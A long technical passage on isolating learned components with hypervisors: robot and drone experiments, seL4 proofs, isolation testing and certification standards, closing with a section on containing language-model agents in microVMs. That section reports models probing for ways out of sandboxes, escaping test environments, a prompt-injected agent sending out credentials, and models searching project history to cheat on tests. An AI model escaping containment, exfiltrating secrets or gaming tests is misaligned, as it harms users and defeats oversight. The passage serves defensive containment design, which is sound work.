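The first five steps take less than 13 microseconds in total, even if each takes its maximum time, so the critical core probably had time for the prediction that Nesti and colleagues left out.

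The complete exchange includes sending the state, running the network and returning the command. The slowest exchange took almost 14 times as long as the fastest, although the network does the same small calculation every time. Linux and the deep-learning framework are the most likely causes of this variation. The slowest exchange left only 24 microseconds of the 4-millisecond period, and 10,000 consecutive cycles last 40 seconds, so a longer run could well include a late command.

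A late command need not endanger the pole, because the monitor then switches to the fallback controller. The 24-microsecond margin therefore affects how often the network can be in control. Safety depends on the much shorter steps that run on Erika's core, and on Linux being unable to delay them past their deadlines.

### The rover's safety zones

The rover drives itself along a corridor about 20 metres long, with one left turn and one right turn. Its board has a chip from the same family as the pendulum's, with two cores for each partition. The critical partition controls the lidar and the motors. The untrusted partition has the camera and a wireless internet connection.

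Software in the critical partition discards lidar points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances: straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. It sends these to the network, which returns a forward speed and a turning rate. The rover uses its camera only to detect a printed code at the end of the corridor, so the steering network receives no images.

The round trip through the two one-way buffers takes about 10 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the control period of 100 milliseconds. The lidar sets that period, since it produces ten scans a second. In all 3,000 runs, the critical partition finished its cycle in time, including the wait for the network's output.

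The output monitor divides the space around the rover into three zones according to the distance to the nearest obstacle:

- In the outer zone, the critical partition limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second.
- In the middle zone, it limits the rover to 1 metre per second.
- In the inner zone, it stops the rover, and a person has to approve a restart.

The researchers set these limits by experiment because the wheels slip on the corridor floor. To test the zones ahead of the rover, they replaced the network's commands with a constant speed close to the rover's maximum of 3 metres per second and drove it at a wall. The zones slowed the rover and stopped it before it hit the wall.

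The case for the size of the side zones is weaker. The researchers made them smaller because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor only 2 metres wide. They also argue that the smaller zones are enough because the network can't command more than 1 metre per second. But this limit comes from the network's last layer, which is in the untrusted partition, where an intruder could remove it. The critical partition should apply the same limit itself. It should also refuse commands to reverse, because all three distances are ahead of the rover.

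The same assumption affects how easily engineers can update the network. According to Accelerat, an advantage of partitioning is that engineers can change the untrusted side every few months without recertifying the critical side. On the rover, a new network with a higher top speed would invalidate the argument for the side zones, even if the critical partition had not changed.

### The thrown box and the simulated attack

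In one test, the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond lidar period. At 1 metre per second, the rover travels up to 10 centimetres in that time, and then needs more distance to brake.

This result is evidence that the monitor responds quickly. It does not show that the monitor can detect an obstacle the network has missed, because both received the same lidar distances. A false lidar distance would mislead both. Nesti and colleagues recorded no such errors but recommend a separate check for sensor faults.

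In the second test, the researchers imitated an attack by doubling the network's output, which allowed it to command up to 2 metres per second. The rover still reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop, but it weaved along the straight section and came so close to the walls that the monitor limited its speed several times. They suggest that the network drove badly because it had never driven so fast.

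To make this attack possible, the researchers had programmed the network's controller to accept a multiplier from outside through a ROS 2 topic. They concede that this may not count as a proper cyberattack. The attacker never tried to read the critical partition's memory, reach its devices or slow it down. The result would have been the same if the hypervisor had let the untrusted partition do all three, so the test gives evidence about the monitor but not about the hypervisor.

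It was also a mild test of the monitor. Doubling a command preserves its direction, so the network was still steering to follow the corridor. A hostile program could steer towards the nearest wall at full speed, and the small side zones would then have to stop the rover.

The rover's critical partition also contains far more code than the pendulum's. It runs Ubuntu Linux, ROS 2 and ready-made software for the lidar and motors, because Linux already had the drivers the researchers needed. They removed unnecessary services and gave this copy of Linux no internet access, which leaves an intruder fewer ways in. But the monitor cannot run if this Linux system crashes, so all of it belongs to the trusted computing base. A designer who accepts this arrangement should at least ensure that the motor controller halts the wheels when commands stop arriving.

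### The drone and its accelerator

The networks in the pendulum and the rover are small enough to run on ordinary processor cores. The drone uses YOLOv3, a much larger network that detects objects in camera images, so Cittadini and colleagues run it on an accelerator. They built the accelerator in the chip's programmable logic instead of using a graphics processor, because programmable logic uses less power and has more predictable running times.

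Linux has the accelerator, the camera and three cores. The fourth core runs FreeRTOS, another small real-time operating system. It controls the motors and reads the motion sensor, two lidars and the pilot's radio. The pilot can therefore take manual control without relying on Linux.

The critical partition's device interfaces are also circuits in the programmable logic. CLARE gives each circuit to only one partition, but this does not protect the circuits if Linux can reload the logic. An intruder could then replace the circuit that drives the motors, so the designer must allow only trusted software to reload the logic.

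Linux sends messages over two channels. One carries *setpoints*, the positions that the flight controller should aim for. The other carries heartbeats, regular signals that show Linux and the tracking program are still running.

The network itself was not the slowest part of the software:

| Step | Shortest (ms) | Average (ms) | Longest (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the image on the processor | 24.5 | 25.5 | 31.8 |
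| Run the network on the accelerator | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| Extract the detected objects on the processor | 27.4 | 30.7 | 35.5 |

The accelerator's running time varied by less than a millisecond, but it accounted for only about 9 of the 65 milliseconds of work on each image. Cittadini and colleagues used the three Linux cores to work on several images at once, which raised the rate from 16 to 27 images per second. *Accelerating deep neural networks on heterogeneous computing platforms* (Cittadini, 2025) describes a later accelerator that also handles the steps before and after the network.

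With Linux on three cores, adding the hypervisor barely changed the detection rate. The researchers kept the FreeRTOS core from using the memory bus in this test, so the result excludes interference between partitions. Giving Linux all four cores, without a hypervisor, raised the average rate from 27.5 to 29.6 images per second. The critical partition therefore reduced the detection rate by about 7%. The loss might have been larger with a faster camera, since this one supplied only 30 images per second.

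The critical core's four tasks used only about 16% of its time, even at their longest measured execution times. But the researchers measured each task by itself, so the figures do not bound how much the accelerator's memory traffic could slow the flight controller.

During an hour of operation, setpoints took between 0.89 and 9.5 milliseconds to reach the task that uses them. The channel accounted for less than 1 microsecond of this. Most of the delay came from waiting for the receiving task, which runs every 10 milliseconds. Including image processing, a setpoint can be about 75 milliseconds old when the critical partition uses it, or older if images have to queue.

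### When Linux fails in flight

The critical partition checks for heartbeats every 4 milliseconds and takes over after three checks without a new one, so it should detect a Linux failure in 8 to 12 milliseconds. Cittadini and colleagues caused a fault in Linux while the drone was turning to follow a target, and the fallback controller took over after about 10 milliseconds. The drone turned slightly too far, then settled at the heading it had when the fallback controller took over. Without the fallback controller, it would have kept spinning on the last setpoint it received.

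This directly tests one kind of failure, in which Linux goes silent. The test controlled only the drone's heading, so it does not show how well the drone would recover while flying towards something. A failure of the tracking program alone would take longer to detect because, at 27 images per second, new setpoints arrive only about every 37 milliseconds, and three missed 4-millisecond checks would be normal.

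Heartbeats do not help if an intruder keeps sending them along with dangerous setpoints. For that case, the critical partition uses the lidars to keep the drone a minimum distance from obstacles. One lidar points forwards and the other backwards, so a setpoint could still send the drone sideways into a wall. The critical partition also cannot use the lidars to check whether the drone is following the right target.

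### What the designs cost

Nesti and colleagues report that the hypervisor required specialist knowledge, its own configuration and its own tools. The pendulum was fairly simple to divide between partitions. The rover was harder because both partitions needed Ethernet and USB ports, and splitting the ports complicated design, testing and debugging. They had to reallocate devices several times. With ROS 2, they did not have to write drivers, but it took up a second core in the critical partition.

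The pendulum system did not use ROS 2, but it needed a custom circuit to read its encoders. Communication between partitions can take up a significant part of its 4-millisecond period, so the researchers had to time each task carefully. For the drone, Cittadini and colleagues built four custom device interfaces in the programmable logic and wrote efficient drivers for them from scratch. The extra power that isolation uses is still unknown for the pendulum and the rover. Nesti and colleagues plan to measure it and the delays that larger, accelerated networks would add.

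## Proving, testing and certifying the isolation

The pendulum, rover and drone experiments included no attempts to break through the hypervisor, so the claim that it contains the car's learned component needs other evidence. A mathematical proof can cover every input to the code it describes, but it relies on assumptions about the hardware and other code. Tests run on the real chip but cover only the situations the testers have thought of. Certifiers consider both kinds of evidence, along with the harm that would follow if the learned component were wrong.

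### Noninterference

Rushby's Gold Standard requires the software in one partition to be "unaffected" by the others, but it must still allow intended messages. *Noninterference* makes that exception precise by requiring that nothing one partition does changes what another observes, unless a written policy permits information to flow between them.

The definition compares a run of the machine with an edited version of the same run. Let α be the sequence of actions that all the partitions perform. For a partition P, purge(α, P) is the same sequence without the actions of any partition that the policy forbids to influence P. Noninterference requires, for every α and every P:

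> view(run(α), P) = view(run(purge(α, P)), P)

Here run(α) is the state of the machine after the actions in α, and view(s, P) is everything that P can observe in state s.

Suppose Linux and the brake program share one channel, which Linux writes to and the brake program reads from. The policy permits information to flow from Linux to the brake program but not back. If P is Linux, the edited run leaves out everything the brake program did, and Linux must still read the same values. The system fails this test if the brake program can leave a radar reading in a register that Linux reads next.

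If P is the brake program, the purge removes nothing, because Linux is allowed to influence the brake program. The equation is then true by definition, even if Linux can overwrite the brake program's memory. A useful policy must allow Linux to influence the channel and the channel to influence the brake program, but forbid Linux from influencing the brake program directly. For such policies, the property is called *intransitive noninterference*. Its purge keeps a Linux action only if the effect could have reached the brake program through the channel.

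The table applies this policy to pairs of runs that differ in one respect.

| Difference between the two runs | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Linux processes different images but writes the same reports | The brake program behaves identically |
| Linux tries to write to the brake program's memory in one run only | The brake program behaves identically |
| The brake program stores a different radar reading | Linux sees no difference |
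| Linux reports a pedestrian in one run and an empty road in the other | None: the brake program may behave differently |

A missed pedestrian belongs in the last row. A system can satisfy noninterference perfectly and still run the pedestrian over.

Nobody can compare every pair of runs, so a proof works one step at a time. It shows that if two states look the same to the brake program, and the channel holds the same data in both, they still look the same after any single step. Repeating the argument extends the result to runs of any length.

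### What the seL4 proofs cover

The seL4 developers produced the first proof of information-flow security for the source code of a general-purpose kernel, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. They began by specifying in formal logic what each system call does, then proved that the C code follows this specification, a property called functional correctness.

They then proved that the specification can enforce three security properties, which Barry (2026) described in a talk at the September seL4 Summit. *Integrity* means an application cannot change data without authorisation. *Availability* means it cannot interfere with another application's access to resources. *Confidentiality* means it cannot learn information without authorisation. The confidentiality proof uses a form of intransitive noninterference. Because the C code follows the specification, it has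 these properties too.

The first version of the confidentiality proof, from 2013, covered 8,830 lines of C. It deals with *storage channels*, which carry information through values the kernel stores. In many kernels, for example, one program can signal to another by using up a shared pool of kernel memory. seL4 has no such pool. A program that needs a new page table or thread must supply the memory from its own share (Heiser, 2026, *seL4*). The proof does not cover timing channels, and the work on time protection that would extend it to them is unfinished.

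The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to apply:

- The hardware works as specified, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The assembly code is correct. On Arm, this is about 340 lines.
- The kernel manages the caches and the store of recent address translations correctly.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
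- Devices that use DMA are absent or do not misbehave.

The DMA assumption causes the most trouble in the car, because the camera interface and the neural network's accelerator may both use DMA. An IOMMU can restrict them, but the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified configuration accounts for the IOMMU, so the designer has to show separately that its tables are correct. Meier and Liu (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, object more broadly that the hardware assumptions do not match modern chips, which contain many small processors running their own untrustworthy firmware.

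The original proof also assumed that the compiler was correct. On 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, automatic tools now prove that the compiled kernel matches its C source, so the designer need not trust the compiler there. In 2026 the seL4 developers had to correct for an error in GCC 14.2, which had compiled one system call wrongly on RISC-V.

### Which processors have which proofs

The proofs apply to particular processors and settings. *The Next 700 Verified seL4 Platforms* (Klein, 2025) lists 29 platforms that run seL4, and the seL4 Foundation's list of verified configurations covers seven. The table combines the Foundation's list with results announced up to September 2026. Running Linux as a guest requires seL4's hypervisor mode.

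| Configuration | Hypervisor mode | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V, mixed-criticality version | No | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Yes | No | No |

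*seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* announced the newest of these, the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, in summer 2026. This proof is also the most useful for the car, because no other configuration has both hypervisor mode and the security proofs. Barry explained that the developers needed new proof techniques for virtual processors, whose contents can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches between programs.

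Even this proof doesn't cover the car's design, which gives Linux three cores and the brake program one. Heiser states that the verification applies only to a single core. Work is in progress on a *multikernel*, with a separate copy of the kernel on each core. Until that is finished, a designer who wants a verified kernel must run Linux and the brake program in turn on one core, which may leave too little time for the camera software.

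The mixed-criticality version of seL4 can limit a task's processor time, for example to 2 microseconds in every 10, which matters for meeting deadlines. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that this version's functional correctness proof is complete on RISC-V and that the team will port the proof to 64-bit Arm. Heiser expected the version's verification to finish in 2027. A timing analysis for the brake program would also need the longest time the kernel itself can take, which engineers have calculated for open-source 64-bit RISC-V cores.

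A verified kernel does not make the brake program correct. To verify that program too, engineers need to know exactly what each system call guarantees. Sison points out that nobody has proved that the kernel's specification guarantees what a programmer would expect from reading its reference manual. The proof is especially hard for calls that wait for another program, because any number of other events can happen before the call returns. Sison's group has nearly finished the proofs for a few such cases.

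The original functional correctness proof took 11 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, which is another reason to keep drivers and virtual devices out of the hypervisor.

### Flaws in unverified and verified code

seL4's own security fixes show how much difference a proof makes, because the same developers maintain both verified and unverified configurations. Several serious flaws were in configurations without a proof:

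- In July 2024, they fixed a crash that affected Arm systems using several cores and hypervisor mode together, as the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) records.
- In November 2025, they fixed a crash in the x86 hypervisor code. The fault had been present from version 4.0.0 to 13.0.0, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025).
- In July 2026, they fixed a flaw that let a hostile x86 guest run its own code in the kernel, if the program managing its virtual machine cooperated.

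The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes the last of these and two flaws that did reach verified configurations. One could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm during cache maintenance. The other could leak a processor register's value from one thread to another on Arm. Neither contradicted the proofs, because both were in operations that the proofs assume to be correct.

The crash on 32-bit Arm also shows the value of a static configuration. A program could trigger it only with permission to create and remove memory mappings, which two common frameworks for building static seL4 systems do not give their components.

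The developers then audited the code that the proofs do not cover. The AI company Anthropic reported several of the problems that version 17.0.0 fixes. A proof's assumptions therefore work best as a list of places to inspect and test.

All the code in a hypervisor without proofs needs that treatment. Heiser cites critical vulnerabilities in three commercial microkernel systems, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, and a rule of thumb of one to three faults per 1,000 lines of code. The rule gives 8 to 25 faults in Bao and 67 to 201 in Xen when applied to Martins and Pinto's line counts. These figures are rough, since careful development reduces the number of faults and many are harmless, but an intruder needs only one serious fault in code that a guest can reach.

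### Deciding what to test

Safety and security standards require isolation but give little guidance on how to test it. Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone (2022), in *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors*, propose a framework for testing it. The framework uses eight mechanisms from an earlier analysis. Four cover memory and devices. They control access to users' memory, to the kernel's memory and to hardware, and give each partition a fixed amount of memory. The other four cover time. They clear processor registers at each switch, schedule partitions in a fixed cycle, limit execution times, and make an operation always take the same time.

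The evaluator then maps each mechanism to the requirements it helps to meet, and each testing technique to the evidence the standard requires. For example, the security standard ISO 15408, also called Common Criteria, can require that a partition be unable to read data left in a resource by its previous user. Clearing the registers helps to meet this requirement, so the evaluator tests whether they are cleared. The framework lets a team reuse test results for both safety and security certification.

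None of the eight mechanisms divides a cache or limits memory bandwidth. A designer using the framework for a multicore chip has to add both, since the largest slowdowns Bechtel and Yun measured came from shared caches.

### Attacking from the Linux partition

The containment claim covers an attacker who controls Linux, so testers should replace Linux with their own program, running with the same privileges as the Linux kernel. An ordinary Linux application cannot attempt many of the attacks available to such an attacker.

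The isolation tests also need a reference run. The tester feeds recorded radar readings and obstacle reports to the brake program while the rest of the Linux partition is idle, and records the brake commands and their timing. Later runs use the same inputs while the test program attacks. Any change in the commands, or any delay beyond the stated bound, is interference. Without a reference run, the tester would notice crashes and missed deadlines but could overlook a slightly altered command.

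The tests can then proceed in four steps:

1. **Review the configuration.** A script lists every page of memory that each partition can reach, directly or through a device, and reports any overlap that is not a declared channel. It should read the tables from the running machine, because the boot software may have loaded something other than the files the engineers reviewed. People then check shared clock and reset controls, shared DMA controllers, and debug interfaces that can read memory.
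2. **Inject faults.** The test program tries to read and write memory outside its partition, directs each DMA device at the brake program's memory, and asks the firmware to restart the computer or switch off a core. It also crashes, hangs, floods the brake program with interrupts and changes reports while the brake program is copying them.
3. **Fuzz the hypervisor.** A *fuzzer* sends large numbers of unusual requests to find one that the code handles wrongly. For a hypervisor, these include calls from the guest, accesses to shared controls and instructions that the hypervisor decodes.
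4. **Apply the worst load.** Every Linux core writes continually to large arrays, some of them aimed at a single memory bank, while the accelerator and other devices transfer data at full speed. The tester looks for the slowest brake cycle and compares it with the calculated bound.

Fault injection can take a long time. A machine with 4 gigabytes of memory has about a million pages, and Jailhouse stops a partition after a forbidden access, so the partition must restart before the next attempt. If each restart takes 8 seconds, trying every page takes more than three months. Testers can instead check all the tables with the script and try a sample of pages, or use a test version of the hypervisor that records each forbidden access and continues. The final version still needs a few tests because its code differs from the test version's.

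Fuzzing a hypervisor with random requests works poorly, because the hypervisor rejects most of them at its first check. IRIS, which researchers in Naples published in 2023, instead records the interactions between a real guest and the hypervisor, for example while an operating system starts, and replays them to bring the hypervisor into a realistic state. A fuzzer can then change individual values. The researchers demonstrated this on Xen.

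A fuzzer can easily miss a failure that doesn't crash anything. Testers should therefore fill the brake program's unused memory with a known pattern and check that the pattern is unchanged after each batch of requests. They should also measure which parts of the hypervisor the requests have reached, because a million requests that run the same few lines provide little evidence of isolation.

Outside attackers may try things that the team hasn't considered. At the DEF CON security conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited participants to try to take over a drone that used seL4. Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. This is encouraging, but the participants had limited time, and a better-funded team might still succeed.

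Engineers have to repeat the isolation tests after changing the hypervisor, the firmware, the memory layout or the devices assigned to each partition. Retraining the network doesn't by itself require new tests, because the test program already behaves worse than any network would. But if the retrained network needs a new device or a larger memory budget, engineers have to run the tests again.

### What a clean run supports

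Nesti and colleagues measured 10,000 exchanges with the pendulum's network, and none exceeded the 4-millisecond period. To see what this result supports, suppose each exchange has the same chance p of running over, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no overrun in n exchanges is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value for which this chance is only 5%:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

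For 10,000 exchanges, the limit on the overrun rate is about 3 in 10,000. The pendulum performs 250 exchanges a second, so the result does not exclude an average of one overrun every 13 seconds. The rover completed 3,000 cycles on time at ten a second, which does not exclude an average of one overrun every 100 seconds.

Failure-free testing has to last about three times as long as the interval between failures that the designer wants to claim. For example, three hours of testing without an overrun support a claim of at most one overrun an hour. Aircraft engineers usually aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and supporting that claim directly by testing would take about 340,000 years.

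It is also optimistic to assume that the exchanges are independent. If Linux runs a demanding maintenance task once an hour, a test of a few minutes will probably miss it, and all the exchanges will look equally good. Testers should spread the measurements over restarts, temperatures and different combinations of load.

Random sampling cannot show that the brake program will meet its deadline despite an intruder, who can choose a pattern of memory accesses that the tests omitted. That claim therefore depends on the bound calculated from the bandwidth limits. Testing can reveal an error in the calculation if a cycle exceeds the bound, but it cannot prove the calculation correct.

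### What aviation and automotive standards require

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns each component a level from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where failure has no effect on safety. A partitioned component must not contaminate another's code, data or input and output, and it may "consume shared processor resources only during its scheduled period of execution". The software that provides the partitioning must meet at least the highest level assigned to any component it separates, so a hypervisor that runs level A software must also meet level A.

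As Cesarano and colleagues point out, a rule against contamination does not forbid a partition from reading another's data. Safety and security also have different timing requirements. Safety requires that one partition's use of the hardware not make it unavailable to another, while security requires that the other partition not even be able to detect that use. A safety certificate therefore cannot simply replace a security certificate, or vice versa.

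The rule about scheduled periods is not enough on multicore chips, where two partitions can each keep to their schedule and still slow each other down through the memory bus. The European aviation regulator EASA addressed this in 2022 with AMC 20-193, which requires the applicant to identify every *interference channel* (the shared hardware through which one core can affect another) and verify the measures that control it. The US regulator followed with equivalent guidance in 2024.

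An applicant who demonstrates robust partitioning of both resources and time may test each application and determine its worst-case running time separately. Otherwise, the applicant must test any software still exposed to interference while all the other software runs in its final configuration. For a system with a neural network, that could mean repeating the critical software's timing tests after every retraining, so the bandwidth limits can save a lot of retesting.

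For cars, ISO 26262 requires *freedom from interference* between components with different safety levels. It defines this as the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. An annex groups the faults to consider under three headings:

| Heading | Examples of faults | Main protection in the car |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and execution | Blocked execution, deadlock, wrong allocation of processor time | Dedicated core, bandwidth limits, no shared locks |
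| Memory | Corrupted contents, access to another component's memory | Second-stage tables and IOMMU |
| Exchange of information | Lost, delayed, repeated or corrupted messages | Sequence number, age check and private copy |

A report that was already wrong when the network produced it isn't an obvious example of any of these, because it arrives once, on time and unaltered. But if the brake program acts on it and the car hits a pedestrian, a failure in one component has caused another to violate a safety requirement, which the definition rules out. A team that uses the annex as a checklist could therefore miss the most important failure.

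Standards for machine learning address the network's own errors. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262. Its topics include training data, safety requirements for the model and the argument that the model meets them. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO has to renew, replace or withdraw within a few years.

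The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, anticipated restrictions on machine learning in components at the two highest assurance levels. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. The concept paper and the consultation proposal show applicants what EASA is likely to want, but neither has the force of an adopted rule.

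### Can the network have a lower certification level?

Developers often argue that partitioning lets them certify the learned component to a lower level than the critical software. This argument is sound for the driver's display, because once partitioning stops a display fault from reaching the brake program, the display's level can depend solely on the effects of its own failure.

The same reasoning does not automatically lower the network's level, because a failure of the network may itself be dangerous. If the brake program brakes only when the network reports an obstacle, a pedestrian the network misses can be killed. The network then needs the level required for that outcome, even if it runs on its own computer.

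DO-178C treats this separately from partitioning. It allows *safety monitoring* to reduce the monitored software's level to the one that corresponds to losing its function. The monitor takes the higher level, must detect the relevant failures, and must not fail together with the function it monitors. ISO 26262 has a comparable method called decomposition. The monitor and fallback controller can take on the whole of a requirement at ASIL D, the highest level, leaving the network with ordinary quality management, if they are sufficiently independent of the network.

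Partitioning provides part of that independence by preventing a crash in Linux from disabling the monitor. It doesn't give the monitor a radar or enable the fallback controller to stop in time.

The lower level is therefore justified only if no critical function relies on unchecked output from the network. Such reliance is easy to overlook. Bansal and colleagues' second lidar check took lane boundaries from a network and ignored obstacles outside them, so lane detection would still need the higher level. On Nesti and colleagues' rover, the argument for the small side zones relied on a speed limit in the network's last layer.

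To find these cases, engineers can replace each output of the network with the most harmful value that passes the format checks, and simulate the result. They should also simulate combinations of false outputs and outputs that change at the worst moment. If the car violates a safety requirement in any simulation, the network must meet that requirement at its full safety level, or the designer has to add a check.

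The network's error rate also affects how reliable the monitor has to be. Suppose a dangerous event may occur at most once in 100 million hours, and the network makes a dangerous error once an hour. The monitor and fallback controller must then handle all but one in 100 million errors. If the network makes a dangerous error only once in 1,000 hours, they have the much easier target of handling all but one in 100,000. But the safety case then depends on the network's error rate, so the designer needs evidence for that rate at the assurance level of the original requirement, and retraining can invalidate that evidence. A designer who wants to keep the network at a low assurance level has to assume that it can be wrong at any time.

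Where stopping is dangerous, as on a motorway, losing the network's output is also a hazard. Unless the fallback controller can reach the hard shoulder by itself, the designer has to certify the network to the level this hazard requires.

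## Running language-model agents in virtual machines

A language-model agent is a learned component that writes and runs its own programs. It consists of a model, which produces text, and an ordinary program called the *agent loop*, which carries out the commands in that text and sends the results back to the model. For example, a company might ask an agent to fix a failing test in its online shop's code. The agent reads the code, edits it, installs packages from the internet and runs the test until it passes.

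The agent goes into an untrusted partition, like the car's network. That network can only fill in a 208-byte report, but an agent can write any program, so nobody can list in advance what it might do. It may also keep trying when something blocks it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models stopped when they met the limits of a *sandbox*, a restricted environment for untrusted software, but that a newer model often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

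The agent also can't do its job in complete isolation. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) observes that it needs a network, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and that it can do harm through each. Its output is text, code or actions, so an output monitor can't check it against a physical limit such as a stopping distance.

Instructions hidden in a web page or file can redirect an agent, an attack called *prompt injection*. Malicious instructions can also come through the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving a coding agent a prompt that asked it, among routine steps, to send out the employee's cloud credentials. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access could have stopped the agent, because the request appeared to be what the user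 wanted. Designers should therefore assume that the agent is hostile, whatever the reason.

### What the agent shares with the host

The *host* is the computer and operating system on which the agent's sandbox runs. The three common kinds of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host the agent's code can reach.

| Sandbox | What the agent's code shares with the host | What an attacker needs in order to get out |
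|---|---|---|
| Container | The hardware and the host's kernel | A flaw in any part of the kernel that the container can call |
| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The hardware and the part of the host's kernel that gVisor itself uses | Usually a flaw in gVisor, then one in the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | The hardware, the hypervisor and the host code behind each virtual device | A flaw in the hypervisor or in that host code |

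A *user-space kernel* is an ordinary program that handles most of the agent's requests to the operating system, so that few of them reach the real kernel. A *microVM* is a virtual machine with its own kernel and very few virtual devices. Amazon developed Firecracker, one of the best-known systems for running microVMs, for a service that runs customers' programs on demand. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), the company wanted the isolation of virtual machines with the fast start of containers. Ghosh gives start-up times in the low hundreds of milliseconds, short enough to make it practical to use a new microVM for every job.

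Firecracker relies on KVM, the hypervisor in the Apollo prototype, so the host's Linux kernel remains in the trusted computing base. In October 2026, a researcher disclosed a flaw in the kernel's networking code and used it to break out of a Firecracker microVM, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. He had run Firecracker without the restrictions that Amazon recommends for production, and Amazon said its services were unaffected. Anyone who runs their own host still has to install kernel fixes quickly.

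Ordinary virtual machines have more devices and therefore more code to attack. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a warning from the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain an agent skilled at hacking, and that even a virtual display gives it more to exploit. According to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing in 2026 got out of their intended test environments and into other organisations' systems, sometimes through software flaws and sometimes through configuration errors.

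A microVM is the best default for an agent that runs code unattended. However, in an informal survey in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in any sandbox.

### Setting up the virtual machine

Ghosh's open-source system, Box, shows how to set up a microVM for the online shop job. It creates a new Firecracker microVM for each job. It uses fixed versions of Firecracker and the guest kernel, and installs each only if its checksum is correct.

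The designer then includes as few virtual devices as possible, because each one needs a back end on the host. Box's microVM has no network card. Apart from its disks, it has one device for communicating with the host, with separate ports for commands, start-up settings and outbound traffic. Without a network card, the agent can't look up domain names directly, so it can't hide data in those lookups.

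The disks should be disposable. Box makes the system disk read-only and keeps changes to it in memory only until the job ends. It combines a read-only copy of the shop's code with an empty disk that records the agent's edits. The copy leaves out common credential files and the project's history. Leaving out the history also removes a way to cheat, since Anthropic has seen its models search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

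The microVM shouldn't contain any real credentials either. If the agent needs a token for the service that hosts the shop's code, Box gives it a placeholder. When the agent makes a request to that service, a proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real token, but only in one specified part of the request. An intruder who copies the placeholder can't use it anywhere else.

The proxy is also the *policy point*, the program that decides which outbound connections to allow. Box permits connections to a list of named hosts. A request to any other host waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The proxy always refuses connections to addresses on the host's internal network, even if someone has listed them by mistake.

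Next, the designer limits processor cores, memory, disk space and running time. An example in Fedora Magazine gives an agent four cores and 4 gigabytes of memory, and Box stops each job after an hour by default. These limits matter less for meeting deadlines here than in the car, but they stop one agent from using up the host's resources. The designer should also limit spending on paid services, because an agent stuck in a loop can keep calling them for hours.

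When the job ends, the host should destroy the microVM. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* (2026) recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't accumulate in it. Destroying the microVM also removes anything an intruder left there, but not hidden instructions in files that survive the job. Anthropic warns that an agent with a saved memory or a permanent folder may load such instructions every time it starts.

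Fedora Magazine's example gives up some of these protections for convenience. It keeps the agent's login details on a permanent disk that the agent can read and gives the agent the real project folder instead of a copy. A damaging edit therefore affects the host immediately, even though the agent has its own kernel.

Removing a resource is generally safer than guarding it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the head of a company that sells development environments, describes a sandbox rating system that gives its highest strength score when the protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox. According to the article, most of the published ratings come from product documentation rather than tests.

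### Protecting the policy point

Box's proxy runs on the host, so an agent that breaks out to the host could change the rules, take the real credentials and alter the logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the policy point in a second virtual machine. The processor protects each machine's memory from the other machine and from the host, except for the regions they share. The agent's machine can reach files and the network only through the second machine, which keeps applying its rules even if the agent controls its own machine's kernel.

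This design resembles the car's two partitions and their shared channel. Its main drawback is that data moved between the virtual machines 51% to 70% more slowly than between two programs in the same machine. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the slowdown to have little effect on typical agent tasks, but they measured it on a development board that only approximates the hardware they designed for. The design also leaves some timing channels open and adds the policy point to the trusted computing base.

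Another precaution is to layer controls so that a single failure doesn't defeat containment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes network controls designed so that an intruder who takes over one job or supporting service still can't reach the internet. Digital Trends reports that NVIDIA sells an additional safeguard that runs on separate hardware and, according to the company, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

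Isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. Anthropic's business customers found that the security software on their computers couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Box records every request that crosses the boundary in a log that the agent can't change. But if the agent runs a script containing a hundred commands, the log shows only the command that started it and whatever the script sent outside.

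### Graphics processors and the model

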